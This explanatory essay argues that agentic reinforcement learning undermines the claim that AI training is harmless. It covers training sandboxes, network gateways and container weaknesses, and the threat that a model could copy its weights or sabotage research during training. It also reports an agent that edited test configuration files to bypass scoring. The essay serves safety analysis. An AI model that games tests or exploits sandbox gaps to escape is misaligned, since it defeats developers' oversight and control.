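# The growth of agentic reinforcement learning and the claim that AI training is safe

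## How language models are trained and why pretraining was thought harmless

A large language model is a neural network, a long sequence of multiplications and additions whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train the model by setting these weights in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large stored collection. In post-training, which covers everything afterwards, developers turn the predictor into a chatbot or a coding agent. They do this partly by having it imitate examples and partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rates the attempts, and developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

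Some people who worry about advanced AI worry about what happens during training as well as after release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by the research group METR in January 2025, describes AI agents that might sabotage a company's research or copy their own weights to outside computers. METR adds that this could happen during training, too early for a test scheduled just before release to catch it. One reply is that training consists almost entirely of pretraining, and that a model in pretraining has no means of acting.

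### Pretraining

Before pretraining starts, the developer assembles a corpus and cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A trillion tokens take up roughly three to five terabytes, according to the RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a 2026 lecture, and labs gather and filter ten to twenty times more data than they end up using. The training program then works through the corpus and, at each position, has the network compute a probability for every token that might come next. The program's job is to lower the loss:

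$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $T$ for the number of tokens, $x_t$ for the actual token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ for the probability the model gave that token based on the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a position adds almost nothing to the sum if that probability was close to one, 0.69 if it was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The same average, computed on text the model has not been trained on, is its pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2.3 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

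In a pretraining step, the only lasting effect of a model's prediction is a tiny adjustment to its weights, which matters for the safety argument. Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "the cat sat on the mat". The network gets the first five words and gives "mat" a probability of, say, 20%. The training program works out how a small change to each weight would have raised that probability, makes the change, and discards the prediction. For the next position, the network gets the words the human author wrote, not its own prediction. Even if it had given "keyboard" nearly all the probability, the next word in its input would still be "mat".

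The safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, called this "postdiction" because somebody probably wrote the hidden next word years before the model guesses it. A forecaster can sometimes make a forecast come true, as when investors follow a tip and push up the price of the stock. But a model's guess can't change a word that is already written, so, Byrnes wrote, "there's no training incentive to manipulate the world."

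This training produces a base model, which continues text and does little else without further training. In an example from the RLHF Book, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. For readers with a background in mathematics or physics, *Large Language Models* (Douglas, 2023) goes through some of the current ideas about how training on such a narrow task produces a model that can do others.

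Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. A checkpoint is a file that does nothing until someone runs it. Developers can load and test it, or go back to it if later training goes wrong.

### Reinforcement learning in the chatbots of 2022 and 2023

RL has no stored answer to compare against. The model gets a prompt $x$ and produces an attempt $y$, a scoring rule assigns the attempt a number $r(x,y)$, and the training program changes the weights so as to raise the average score:

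$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right]$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ is the model's probability distribution over possible attempts. One pass from prompt to score is an episode. In the simplest version, each weight update makes the tokens of a high-scoring attempt more likely and those of a low-scoring attempt less likely. The model therefore generates the material it learns from, and what it can do while generating it depends on what an attempt consists of.

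*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgment. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations on some 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers each, and OpenAI trained a second, smaller network, the reward model, to predict which answers they would prefer. The last step was RL, on 31,000 prompts. Each attempt was a single piece of text: the model received one customer prompt and wrote one answer, the reward model scored it, and the episode ended. The model could not use tools or take another turn. Contractors had read samples of the model's writing in order to rank them, but during the RL step its answers went only to the reward model.

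OpenAI also kept the model close to its starting point. It lowered each score by a penalty that grew as the model drifted from the version trained by imitation. In the final recipe, it also mixed in ordinary pretraining updates, because RL alone had made the model worse at several standard language tests. According to *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same steps, starting from a GPT-3.5 model and again using one response per episode.

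The whole procedure took little computing compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues reported 3,640 petaflop/s-days for pretraining GPT-3, 4.9 for the imitation step, and 60, or 1.6% of the pretraining figure, for the RL model. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations a second, or about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP.) *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gave a lower outside estimate of about 0.2% of pretraining for the stage based on human comparisons, and counted 256,000 episodes of RL. GPT-3 had learned from 300 billion tokens, so pretraining involved more than a million scored predictions for every scored attempt in RL. The later stages also took less time. Andrej Karpathy said in his talk *State of GPT* (2023) that pretraining took months on thousands of processors, while the later stages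 took hours or days.

### The inert-pretraining reply

These facts suggest a reassuring argument. Call it the inert-pretraining reply:

1. In pretraining, a model takes no action that reaches the world.
2. Nearly all of the compute that goes into a model, and nearly all of its capability, come from pretraining.
3. So a model has no real chance to do harm before its developer can test it.

The numbered form is a reconstruction. Several people have stated parts of it, mostly while arguing about something else.

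The computer scientist Boaz Barak came closest to making the whole argument. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, Barak (2023) compared a pretrained model to a forklift, which provides strength for an agent to use but has no aims of its own. In the discussion under the post, he estimated that 99.9% of the FLOP behind a model like GPT-3.5 had gone into the next-token predictor, and described the rest as "an additional light 'adapter'". He thought the imbalance had a practical cause, since nobody could take trillions of training steps by letting a model act and then waiting for a reward.

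Barak combined the two premises in June 2023, in the comments on Holden Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023). He wrote that nearly all of training is optimization over static data, where the AI has no opportunity to act. He added that the later phase involved little interaction with the outside world, and he estimated that it exchanged far fewer bits with it than it takes to specify the model. He was not worried about AI "escaping" in the near future and wanted regulation to focus on deployment, though he allowed that training might need cybersecurity rules.

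Another commenter was unpersuaded by the comparison of compute. The commenter argued that if pretraining had already taught a model in detail how someone would find security holes, a little extra work to point it at a goal might quickly produce a capable agent. Barak agreed, but said the danger would then begin with that adaptation, so the system itself would still pose no danger for most of the training period. This claim is narrower and more careful than the reply's conclusion.

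In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) made a similar case against SB 1047, a California bill. One provision required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down. Howard, who co-wrote an early paper on training language models in stages, objected that the weights are a list of numbers and that "those numbers aren't doing anything", so training did not necessarily call for shutdown controls. He also wrote that the base model takes up more than 99% of computing time, but he used that figure to argue about the bill's definitions and did not connect it to the safety of training.

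Howard also made an exception for cases where a developer connects a model's inputs and outputs to external systems while training continues, for instance to evaluate it. He counted this as a deployment, said that it could cause harm, and wanted the law to cover it like any other deployment, including internal ones. An RL run in which the model operates live software looks a lot like such a case.

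*Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, supported Premise 2. It described the procedure as one that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out with prompts. Researchers call this elicitation, which means making reliable use of an ability that the base model seldom showed. OpenAI reasoned that the procedure had a "limited ability to teach the model new capabilities" because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. A year later, *LIMA* (2023) added experimental evidence. It trained a base model with 65 billion parameters to imitate just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without RL, and produced a strong chatbot that could handle complex requests such as planning a trip. If 1,000 examples were enough, the base model presumably had most of the ability already.

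The best statement of premise 1 is Byrnes's point about postdiction, although he would not have accepted the conclusion. He was writing about a predictor inside a larger agent. He called himself only slightly optimistic about the predictor, and he expected the complete agent to be dangerously misaligned by default. Others reached a similar conclusion without either premise. Andrew Ng (2024), in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, which also attacked SB 1047, argued that "safety is a property of applications", just as nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. On that view, a model in training would be the wrong thing to regulate, however developers had trained it.

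### Why the conclusion needs both premises

For the models of 2022 and 2023, this was a reasonable argument. A developer could finish pretraining, stop, and examine the base checkpoint. The RL that followed used a percent or two as much compute as pretraining, and during it the model only wrote answers for another network to score. InstructGPT's results also fit the idea that RL mainly changed how the model used the abilities it already had. Contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but it improved little or not at all on standard language tests. A developer who tested such a model only at the end of training took a small risk, because the model had gained little new ability during RL and had almost no chance to use it.

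Premise 1 also has critics. One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that training could produce a deceptive model merely because such a model is simple, even without any incentive to manipulate anyone. Byrnes's own *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* had described how a predictor in an interactive environment might start to give manipulative answers.

The growth of agentic RL is a separate problem for the reply. In agentic RL, an attempt consists of many actions, such as running code, browsing or using software. Developers put much more computing power into it from 2024 on, and in 2026 they were still extending RL toward longer tasks, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, discussed in The Transcript Desk's interview *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026). None of this affects premise 1, because developers still begin with pretraining,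 where the corpus exists before the run begins and the program discards the predictions. A talk at the 2026 AI Engineer World's Fair conference showed pretraining in the pipelines of three recent models, Trinity Large Thinking, GLM-4.5 and GLM-5.

But premise 1 covers only pretraining, and premise 2 allowed people to ignore the rest of the training run. If a large part of a model's ability now arrives during RL, the model acquires that ability while it is acting, and every weight update produces a slightly different model that nobody has tested. Testing the base checkpoint would miss whatever the model learned afterwards, and testing the finished model would come after it had already acted. Premise 2 is also reassuring only if premise 1 is true. If pretraining did give a model some means of acting, pretraining's 99% share of compute would be alarming, because the model would spend nearly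 all of its training in the dangerous stage.

Premise 2 also combines two quantities, compute and capability. Barak openly linked them by reasoning that if intelligence scales with compute, as he thought, then the stage that uses most of the compute supplies most of the intelligence. This is plausible as a rule of thumb within pretraining but much less certain across stages, since a FLOP of RL need not add the same capability as a FLOP of prediction. If a developer used a great deal of compute on RL and gained little ability from it, the compute half of premise 2 would fail but the capability half would still hold.

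A very small stage of training can also make a large difference to what a model reliably does, and InstructGPT was already a mild case. OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimates that the small model's lead on three benchmarks was equivalent to the gain from increasing training compute more than 130-fold. Even if the extra training only elicited abilities the base model already had, it matters to someone worried about harm during training, because a model that reliably carries out a dangerous task is a greater threat than one that could do so but hardly ever does.

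## What a model does during reinforcement learning on agent tasks

In the RL that produced InstructGPT, an episode ended as soon as the model had written one answer. In agentic RL, the model writes a series of commands within an episode. A computer runs each command and returns the output as text, which the model reads before writing the next one. Given a bug report, the model might search the code for the faulty function, edit a file, run the tests, get an error message and edit again, many times before it stops.

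Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, express the difference formally. At turn $t$ the computer is in some state $s_t$, of which the model receives only a partial view. The model takes an action $a_t$, and the state changes to a new one, $s_{t+1}$, that depends on both. Training tries to maximize

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_{T-1} \,\right]$$

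where $R_t$ is the reward at turn $t$ (counting from zero), $T$ is the number of turns, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the episodes that the model produces, and $\gamma$ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. If $T$ is one, this shrinks to the formula for chatbot training. (Many developers simplify it by giving a single score at the end.) The change that matters for safety is in the state: unlike the next word in a corpus, it depends on what the model just did.

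### One training step

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), published in October by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes such a run in detail. Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, for a total of 25,088 episodes. An episode was roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long, so one step used about three billion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an earlier run in which the model reasoned in writing about math and programming questions but used no tools. Each step of that run had 32 questions with 16 answers to each. InstructGPT's entire RL stage had only about ten times as many episodes as one step of Xiaomi's run.

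A training step begins with the choice of tasks. Of Xiaomi's tasks, 68% are programming, 13% visual design, 12% general tool use and 4% cybersecurity, and the rest test how well the model follows its context. Many of the programming tasks come from changes that people made to public software projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the repair. Xiaomi scores the result with tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, and it reruns them eight times to catch any that pass or fail at random. A task together with its computer system, tools and scoring rule is called an environment.

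The training system then starts a sandbox for each attempt. A sandbox is an isolated computer system meant to keep the model's actions from affecting anything outside it. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service Amazon built for this. A typical sandbox there has two virtual processors, 8 GB of memory, and a copy of the project with the software it needs. Amazon created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for 122 training runs. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's version, which has held about 380,000 sandboxes at once. Most coding sandboxes are containers, which start quickly but share the core of the host's operating system with other containers on the same machine. A virtual machine has its own operating system and isolates the model better, but it uses more memory and takes longer to start. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes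 a system that gives every task a small virtual machine.

The model then starts issuing commands from separate servers, and a program called a harness carries them to the sandbox and returns the output. The sandbox keeps edited files, installed software and running processes from one command to the next, so a mistake on turn 5 can still cause trouble on turn 50. In the coding episodes that Yan and colleagues sampled, the sandbox was idle for 74% to 91% of its lifetime while the model produced its next action.

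When the model stops or reaches a limit, the training system scores its work. Amazon's system extracts the model's changes to the code, applies them in a second sandbox, and runs the tests there. It leaves out changes to test configuration files, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. For cybersecurity tasks, Xiaomi has the model construct an input that triggers a known flaw in real software, and a fixed rule checks that the program crashed in the right way and place. On many programming tasks, Xiaomi also has another model compare the attempts, so that a clean repair gets a higher score than a clumsy one that passes the same tests.

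For the larger of Xiaomi's two models, 43.8% of the cost of RL went to producing the episodes, 43.5% to updating the weights, and 12.7% to grading. Pretraining has no equivalent of the first expense, which pays for the model to carry out tasks.

### Comparing attempts and updating the weights

A score means little by itself, since a pass on an easy task is no achievement. Xiaomi therefore compares each attempt with the others at the same task, using a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. If $G$ attempts at a task receive scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, then the advantage of attempt $i$ is

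$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model makes four attempts and one succeeds, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of $(0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2)/4$, or about 0.433. The successful attempt gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$.

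Leaving out some adjustments for length and for the size of the update, the training program then moves the weights in this direction:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is a token that the model wrote in attempt $i$, and $h_{i,t}$ is everything in its context at that point, including the output of earlier commands. Every token the model wrote in the successful attempt becomes somewhat more likely in its context, and every token it wrote in the failed attempts becomes somewhat less likely. RL does not train the model to predict the command output, which serves only as context. Pretraining also changes the log-probability of tokens, but it only raises it, and the tokens come from the corpus rather than from the model.

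If a successful attempt contains ten pointless searches and one good edit, the update makes all eleven actions more likely, and only comparison across many attempts distinguishes the edit from the searches. Xiaomi adds penalties for some identifiable errors, such as malformed tool calls. But the basic formula has no term for how an attempt succeeded, so a shortcut that passes the tests without fixing the problem gets the same +1.73 as a real fix.

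If all the attempts at a task succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Xiaomi filters out such groups of attempts. Training therefore concentrates on tasks the model can do some of the time, and these tasks get harder as the model improves.

Developers use different versions of this formula. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the result depends on the size of the group and on which convention for the standard deviation one uses. Dividing by three instead of four inside the square root changes the example to +1.5 and −0.5. Xiaomi subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, which would give +0.75 and −0.25. Whether developers divide affects how strongly the update reinforces rare successes. With one success in 16 attempts, the standard formula gives that success an advantage of +3.87, compared with +1 if half the attempts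 succeed. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dividing biases training toward tasks on which nearly all attempts score alike, but not dividing gives less weight to the few correct answers on a hard task, which may be the most valuable ones to learn from.

After the update, the new version of the model starts on more tasks. Some kinds of task take much longer than others (the average duration varies by a factor of 66 across Xiaomi's 25 sources of tasks), and waiting for the slowest would leave expensive processors idle. So when Xiaomi has enough finished episodes for a batch, it interrupts the others, updates the weights, and lets the new version continue where the old one left off. The system in *InfiX-V1* does something similar, preserving the sandbox and stopping the task's clock in the meantime. A single episode can begin under one version of the model and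 end under another, so even a test of the version that began it would not cover the whole episode.

### Training on desktop software

Programming suits this method because a computer can check the results. *Qwen-CUA*, which Alibaba's Qwen Team and the XLANG Lab published in August 2026, extends the method to ordinary software. The model receives screenshots and responds by clicking, dragging, scrolling and typing. It works without a command line or a hidden description of what is on the screen, so in principle it can operate almost any program that a person can.

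The Qwen Team assembled about 40,000 tasks and had access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors in Alibaba's cloud. It installed office, scientific, engineering and creative software in sandboxed desktops and filled them with realistic files. For web tasks, it mostly used imitations of popular services, whose contents a program can set, inspect and reset. When an episode ends, a program checks the machine's state and gives a score between 0 and 1. Any route to the right final state counts, so the designers do not have to specify the correct clicks in advance.

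Each update uses 128 tasks and 16 valid attempts at each, with a limit of 100 turns per attempt. Up to 2,000 desktops run at once. A full run of 1,000 updates takes about five days, so it produces a new version of the model about every seven minutes, and it includes as many as two million episodes. The final run modestly raised the score on a separate set of tasks, from 0.734 to a peak of 0.770. But the model had already learned from demonstrations that the Qwen Team had refined over several earlier rounds, so this gain is not an estimate of what RL contributes in general.

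Imitation websites also keep a half-trained model away from real ones. However, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) described computer-use agents running into captchas and other defenses against bots, which suggests that some training involved live websites.

### What differs from pretraining

Byrnes's point that a predictor gains nothing by manipulating the world does not apply to agentic RL, where the score depends on the state of a computer and the model's job is to change that state. This need not lead to bad behavior, and the intended repair is usually a good way to score. But if altering the test files or finding the answer online also raises the score, the update will reinforce that too.

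Some sandboxes have access to the internet. DeepSeek's system lets developers set the rules for each sandbox, and an example printed by Huang and colleagues allows access to PyPI, a public library of Python packages, but blocks the JavaScript equivalent. Amazon now blocks all outgoing connections from its coding sandboxes by default, but only two of the four groups of production runs that Yan and colleagues studied had the block on every sandbox. One practical reason to leave a connection open is that programs often need to download other programs. In Amazon's tests, 11 of 500 known correct solutions got a different verdict when outgoing traffic was blocked.

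Developers also have a reason to block internet access to keep scores accurate, because a model with access can look up the published fix for a bug. Xiaomi isolates its coding sandboxes from the network partly for this reason, and *LEGO-RL* (2026) lists network restrictions that the agent cannot modify among its defenses of the reward. Blocking access also helps contain a dangerous model, but a developer who cares only about accurate scores has less reason to do it on tasks whose answers are not online.

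Scoring a task at the end also rewards persistence, because a model that gives up after its first error gets nothing when another approach might have succeeded. Xiaomi's models generally used more tokens as their benchmark scores rose. In a smaller experiment without the comparative grader, the number of turns and the length of episodes grew rapidly. Xiaomi deducts points for excessive length only from successful attempts, so the deduction does not train a model to give up when it is failing.

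Some of this growth is presumably extra checking or padding rather than persistence through obstacles. Developers can also reward behavior other than persistence. Some of the Qwen Team's tasks leave out necessary information and include a simulated user who supplies it only if asked, so the model does better by asking than by guessing. But nearly every ordinary task rewards carrying on, and developers have to deliberately add tasks in which the right response is to stop.

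### What limits a model during training

The most important limit is that a model acting in a sandbox does not have its own weights on that machine. DeepSeek keeps its training servers on a separate network from the sandboxes, with a single gateway between them. Even a model that took complete control of its sandbox would have to get through that gateway before it could copy itself, which is one of the dangers METR raised.

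How much protection this gives depends on the engineering. In Amazon's system, the model's code runs with administrator rights inside containers that share the host's kernel. Yan and colleagues chose this partly because virtual machines would have needed different hardware or an extra layer of virtualization, and they "do not claim protection against a malicious co-tenant." This setup may be adequate for a model that makes careless mistakes, but it is a weaker barrier against one that is good at finding software flaws. About 1,000 of the 25,000 episodes in each of Xiaomi's training steps teach that skill.

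Episodes are also kept separate. The Qwen Team's system restores a saved copy of the desktop before each attempt and resets the machine afterwards. *LEGO-RL* likewise uses a fresh sandbox for every trial. A hidden file or a program left running normally disappears when the episode ends. Resets can be imperfect. For very short tasks, DeepSeek reuses containers after what Huang and colleagues call "best-effort cleanup", but anything left over from a five-minute programming exercise would probably be of little use in a plan that takes weeks.

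The model also doesn't remember earlier attempts. The 16 attempts at a task run separately, so a model that found a hole in the sandbox during one of them could not pass that information to the others. Only the change in the weights carries over, and it combines the effects of about 25,000 episodes. This makes a secret, long-term plan difficult to pursue during training, but it is much less of an obstacle to a bad habit. If using the hole raised the score, the update would make the same move more likely in thousands of later episodes, even if the model had no memory of finding it.

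Finally, most tasks are narrow. A model that has to repair a date parser or fill in a spreadsheet has no use for money, accomplices or a copy of itself, and it has a limited number of turns to finish. Developers are deliberately relaxing these limits because customers want agents that can handle long projects. Xiaomi trains with contexts of up to a million tokens, and the Qwen Team links tasks into workflows that span several applications, with each phase starting from the final state of the previous one.

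## How much computing power went into reinforcement learning, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI used 1.6% as much compute for InstructGPT's RL as for pretraining GPT-3. Four years later, in February 2026, the company behind the code editor Cursor released a coding model, Composer 1.5, and said it had used more compute after pretraining than during it. If that were typical, premise 2's claim about compute would be false, and the inert-pretraining reply would cover less than half of a model's training.

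It probably isn't typical, but the largest developers have published too little for outsiders to know. The public evidence consists of a few disclosures, a chart without units and some outside estimates, and these don't all measure the same thing.

### Disclosures and estimates

DeepSeek has published the most usable figures. R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that went straight from pretraining to RL, took about 100,000 GPU-hours of RL (a GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI processor). Pretraining its base model, DeepSeek-V3, had taken 2.66 million GPU-hours, so RL added about 3.75% to that total.

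In May 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI computing, collected other organizations' disclosures about RL compute. Nvidia had used 140,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $10^{23}$ FLOP, on RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which was under 1% of the pretraining compute of the Meta model it started from. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch AI estimated less than 0.01%, based on the number of updates and a guess at the length of the answers. Both models did well on benchmarks. But before RL, Nvidia had trained its model to imitate reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft had used reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini had already been through RL, so some of the RL behind the two models' abilities took place at other companies, and the low figures are poor evidence that RL contributes little.

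Epoch AI also quoted a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He wrote that spending on the RL stage was still "small for all players", that raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were hurrying to spend hundreds of millions or billions.

OpenAI's main disclosure is a chart from its launch of o3 in April 2025. It plots scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, against training compute, and shows that the final version of o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The presenters didn't say what kind of training compute they meant. Epoch AI inferred that it was RL compute, because the chart includes an early version of o1 that scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If that were the model's total training compute, it would have solved almost none of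 the problems. The inference is convincing, but the chart doesn't show how much compute either o1 or o3 used in absolute terms.

OpenAI may have held pretraining fixed in the meantime. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) reported for the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. On their account, 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's flagship models came from post-training alone. OpenAI later published nearly identical pretraining losses for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. These losses are consistent with the report on o1 and o3, but they do not show whether the GPT-5 series used the same base model. If Kourabi and Patel are right, every increase in RL compute over that period raised OpenAI's ratio of RL to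 pretraining compute.

xAI made the boldest claim by a large developer. When it released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said that it had run RL "at pretraining scale" on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with over ten times as much compute as before. A chart at the launch showed RL and pretraining as bars of about equal height. xAI gave no FLOP figures, and a company launching a product has an obvious reason to make its training look large. DeepSeek was more restrained in December 2025, when it reported that the post-training budget for DeepSeek-V3.2 exceeded 10% of the cost of pretraining.

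Kourabi and Patel's estimates for two other developers are lower still. They put the Qwen team at Alibaba at around 5% of pretraining compute for post-training in January 2026. They thought Google had probably spent less than 5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch. Google had since spent more on Gemini 3, but they still considered the amount small compared with other labs. They did not explain how they made these estimates.

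Cursor has said that it used more compute for post-training than was used for pretraining. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) calls this the only case in which a lab has plainly written as much. It dates the statement to September 2025, which is too early, since Cursor released its first Composer model that October. Cursor scaled up RL by a factor of 20 on the same pretrained model, but it didn't publish the pretraining or post-training compute in FLOP. The ratio between them depends on the size of the base model as well as on the amount of RL, so a company that starts from a modest base model can reach the same ratio with far less compute than OpenAI or Google would need.

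| Date | Model | Figure | Disclosed or estimated | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, 3.75% of pretraining | Disclosed hours, calculated share | Written answers |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP of RL, about 20% of pretraining | Estimated by Epoch AI | Mainly written answers |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Post-training under 5% of pretraining | Estimated by Kourabi and Patel | Not separated |
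| April 2025 | o3 | Ten times o1's compute | Disclosed multiple; Epoch AI inferred that it refers to RL | Not separated |
| By May 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 GPU-hours of RL, under 1% of pretraining | Disclosed hours, share estimated by Epoch AI | Mainly written answers |
| By May 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning | RL under 0.01% of pretraining | Estimated by Epoch AI | Written answers |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | RL about equal to pretraining | Disclosed, without units | Both |
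| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Post-training over 10% of pretraining cost | Disclosed | Both |
| January 2026 | Qwen models | Post-training about 5% of pretraining | Estimated by Kourabi and Patel | Not separated |
| February 2026 | Composer 1.5 | Post-training greater than pretraining | Disclosed, without units | Mainly agent tasks |

### The forecast of May 2025

Epoch AI forecast from this evidence that RL compute would catch up with the largest training runs "perhaps within a year" if it kept growing tenfold every few months, as it apparently had from o1 to o3. Its growth would then have to slow to about fourfold a year, the growth rate of training compute as a whole.

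The arithmetic is simple. Start with RL at 3.75% of pretraining, let RL grow tenfold every four months and pretraining fourfold a year, and let $t$ be the number of months until the two are equal:

$$0.0375 \times \frac{10^{t/4}}{4^{t/12}} = 1$$

Taking logarithms to base 10 gives

$$t = \frac{\log_{10}(1/0.0375)}{\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\log_{10} 4}{12}} = \frac{1.426}{0.250 - 0.050} \approx 7.1$$

So parity comes after about seven months, or in August 2025 counting from DeepSeek-R1's release. This estimate depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting share. With a starting share of 20%, parity would take three and a half months, and with 1.2% it would take just under ten. If RL compute grew tenfold a year, still a very fast rate, parity would take about three and a half years.

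The slowdown occurs because RL grows into a large share of the total computing power used for training. If pretraining uses 100 units and RL uses 3.75, the first tenfold increase brings RL to 37.5 and raises the total by only about a third, from 103.75 to 137.5. A developer can probably free up that much by postponing other work. The next tenfold increase brings RL to 375 and multiplies the total by about three and a half, to 475, which requires many more processors.

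By their own accounts, xAI and Cursor reached parity between RL and pretraining compute roughly when Epoch AI's forecast said developers might, xAI two months after the forecast was published and Cursor nine months after. DeepSeek did not reach parity in the little over ten months between R1 and V3.2. If its RL compute had grown tenfold every four months, it would have gone from 3.75% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute to nearly twelve times that compute. DeepSeek reported "more than 10%". The true figure could be well above 10%, and the budget may include post-training other than RL, but no company would describe a twelvefold excess that way. The estimates for Qwen and Google also suggest that the pace between o1 and o3 was exceptional.

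Epoch AI had presented its calculation as conditional, and had warned that RL might run short of difficult tasks that a computer can score. Kourabi and Patel's account of the market suggests that such tasks were scarce. One automated project they describe began with 450,000 proposed changes to public software and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, less than 5%. More than 35 companies were selling environments to the labs, and Kourabi and Patel thought demand for coding tasks was so high that buyers were acquiring defunct startups for their private code. Developers could overcome the shortage by spending money, but not as quickly as they could move processors from one job to another.

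OpenAI has not disclosed later figures that continue the series from o1 to o3. The second half of the forecast, that growth would slow after parity, therefore remains untested at OpenAI, whose chart prompted the forecast.

### Several percentages for one run

Even with good disclosures, the share of RL depends on the unit. DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows how much. RL's share in GPU-hours was 3.75%. In FLOP it was probably lower, because processors do less arithmetic per hour in RL. Most of the work consists of generating text one token after another, and the arithmetic units spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that processors reach 15% to 35% of their theoretical speed in pretraining and 5% to 20% in RL. (An appendix uses a still lower range for RL, 1% to 10%.) Taking 10% for R1-Zero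 and their figure for the speed of DeepSeek's type of chip gives

$$100{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.10 \approx 3.6 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so R1-Zero's RL added roughly 1.2%. R1-Zero, one of the models that started the rush into RL, would therefore have used slightly less RL compute relative to pretraining than InstructGPT did.

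RL's share is higher when measured in calendar time. DeepSeek ran R1-Zero's RL on 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, or just over eight days, while pretraining used 2,048 GPUs for nearly eight weeks. RL therefore added about 15% to the time spent on pretraining.

Epoch AI published its figure of 20% for DeepSeek-R1 before DeepSeek released its GPU-hours, basing it on an estimate that RL had required about two trillion tokens and $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Given the published hours, that estimate looks several times too high. At full theoretical speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 100,000 GPU-hours yield only $3.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. R1 had its own, shorter RL run on top of R1-Zero's, and 8-bit arithmetic would double the limit, but to reach the estimated total, the chips would still have had to run far more efficiently than they normally do in RL. Epoch AI had warned of "many uncertainties" in the estimate.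 Outside estimates for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are based on even less information.

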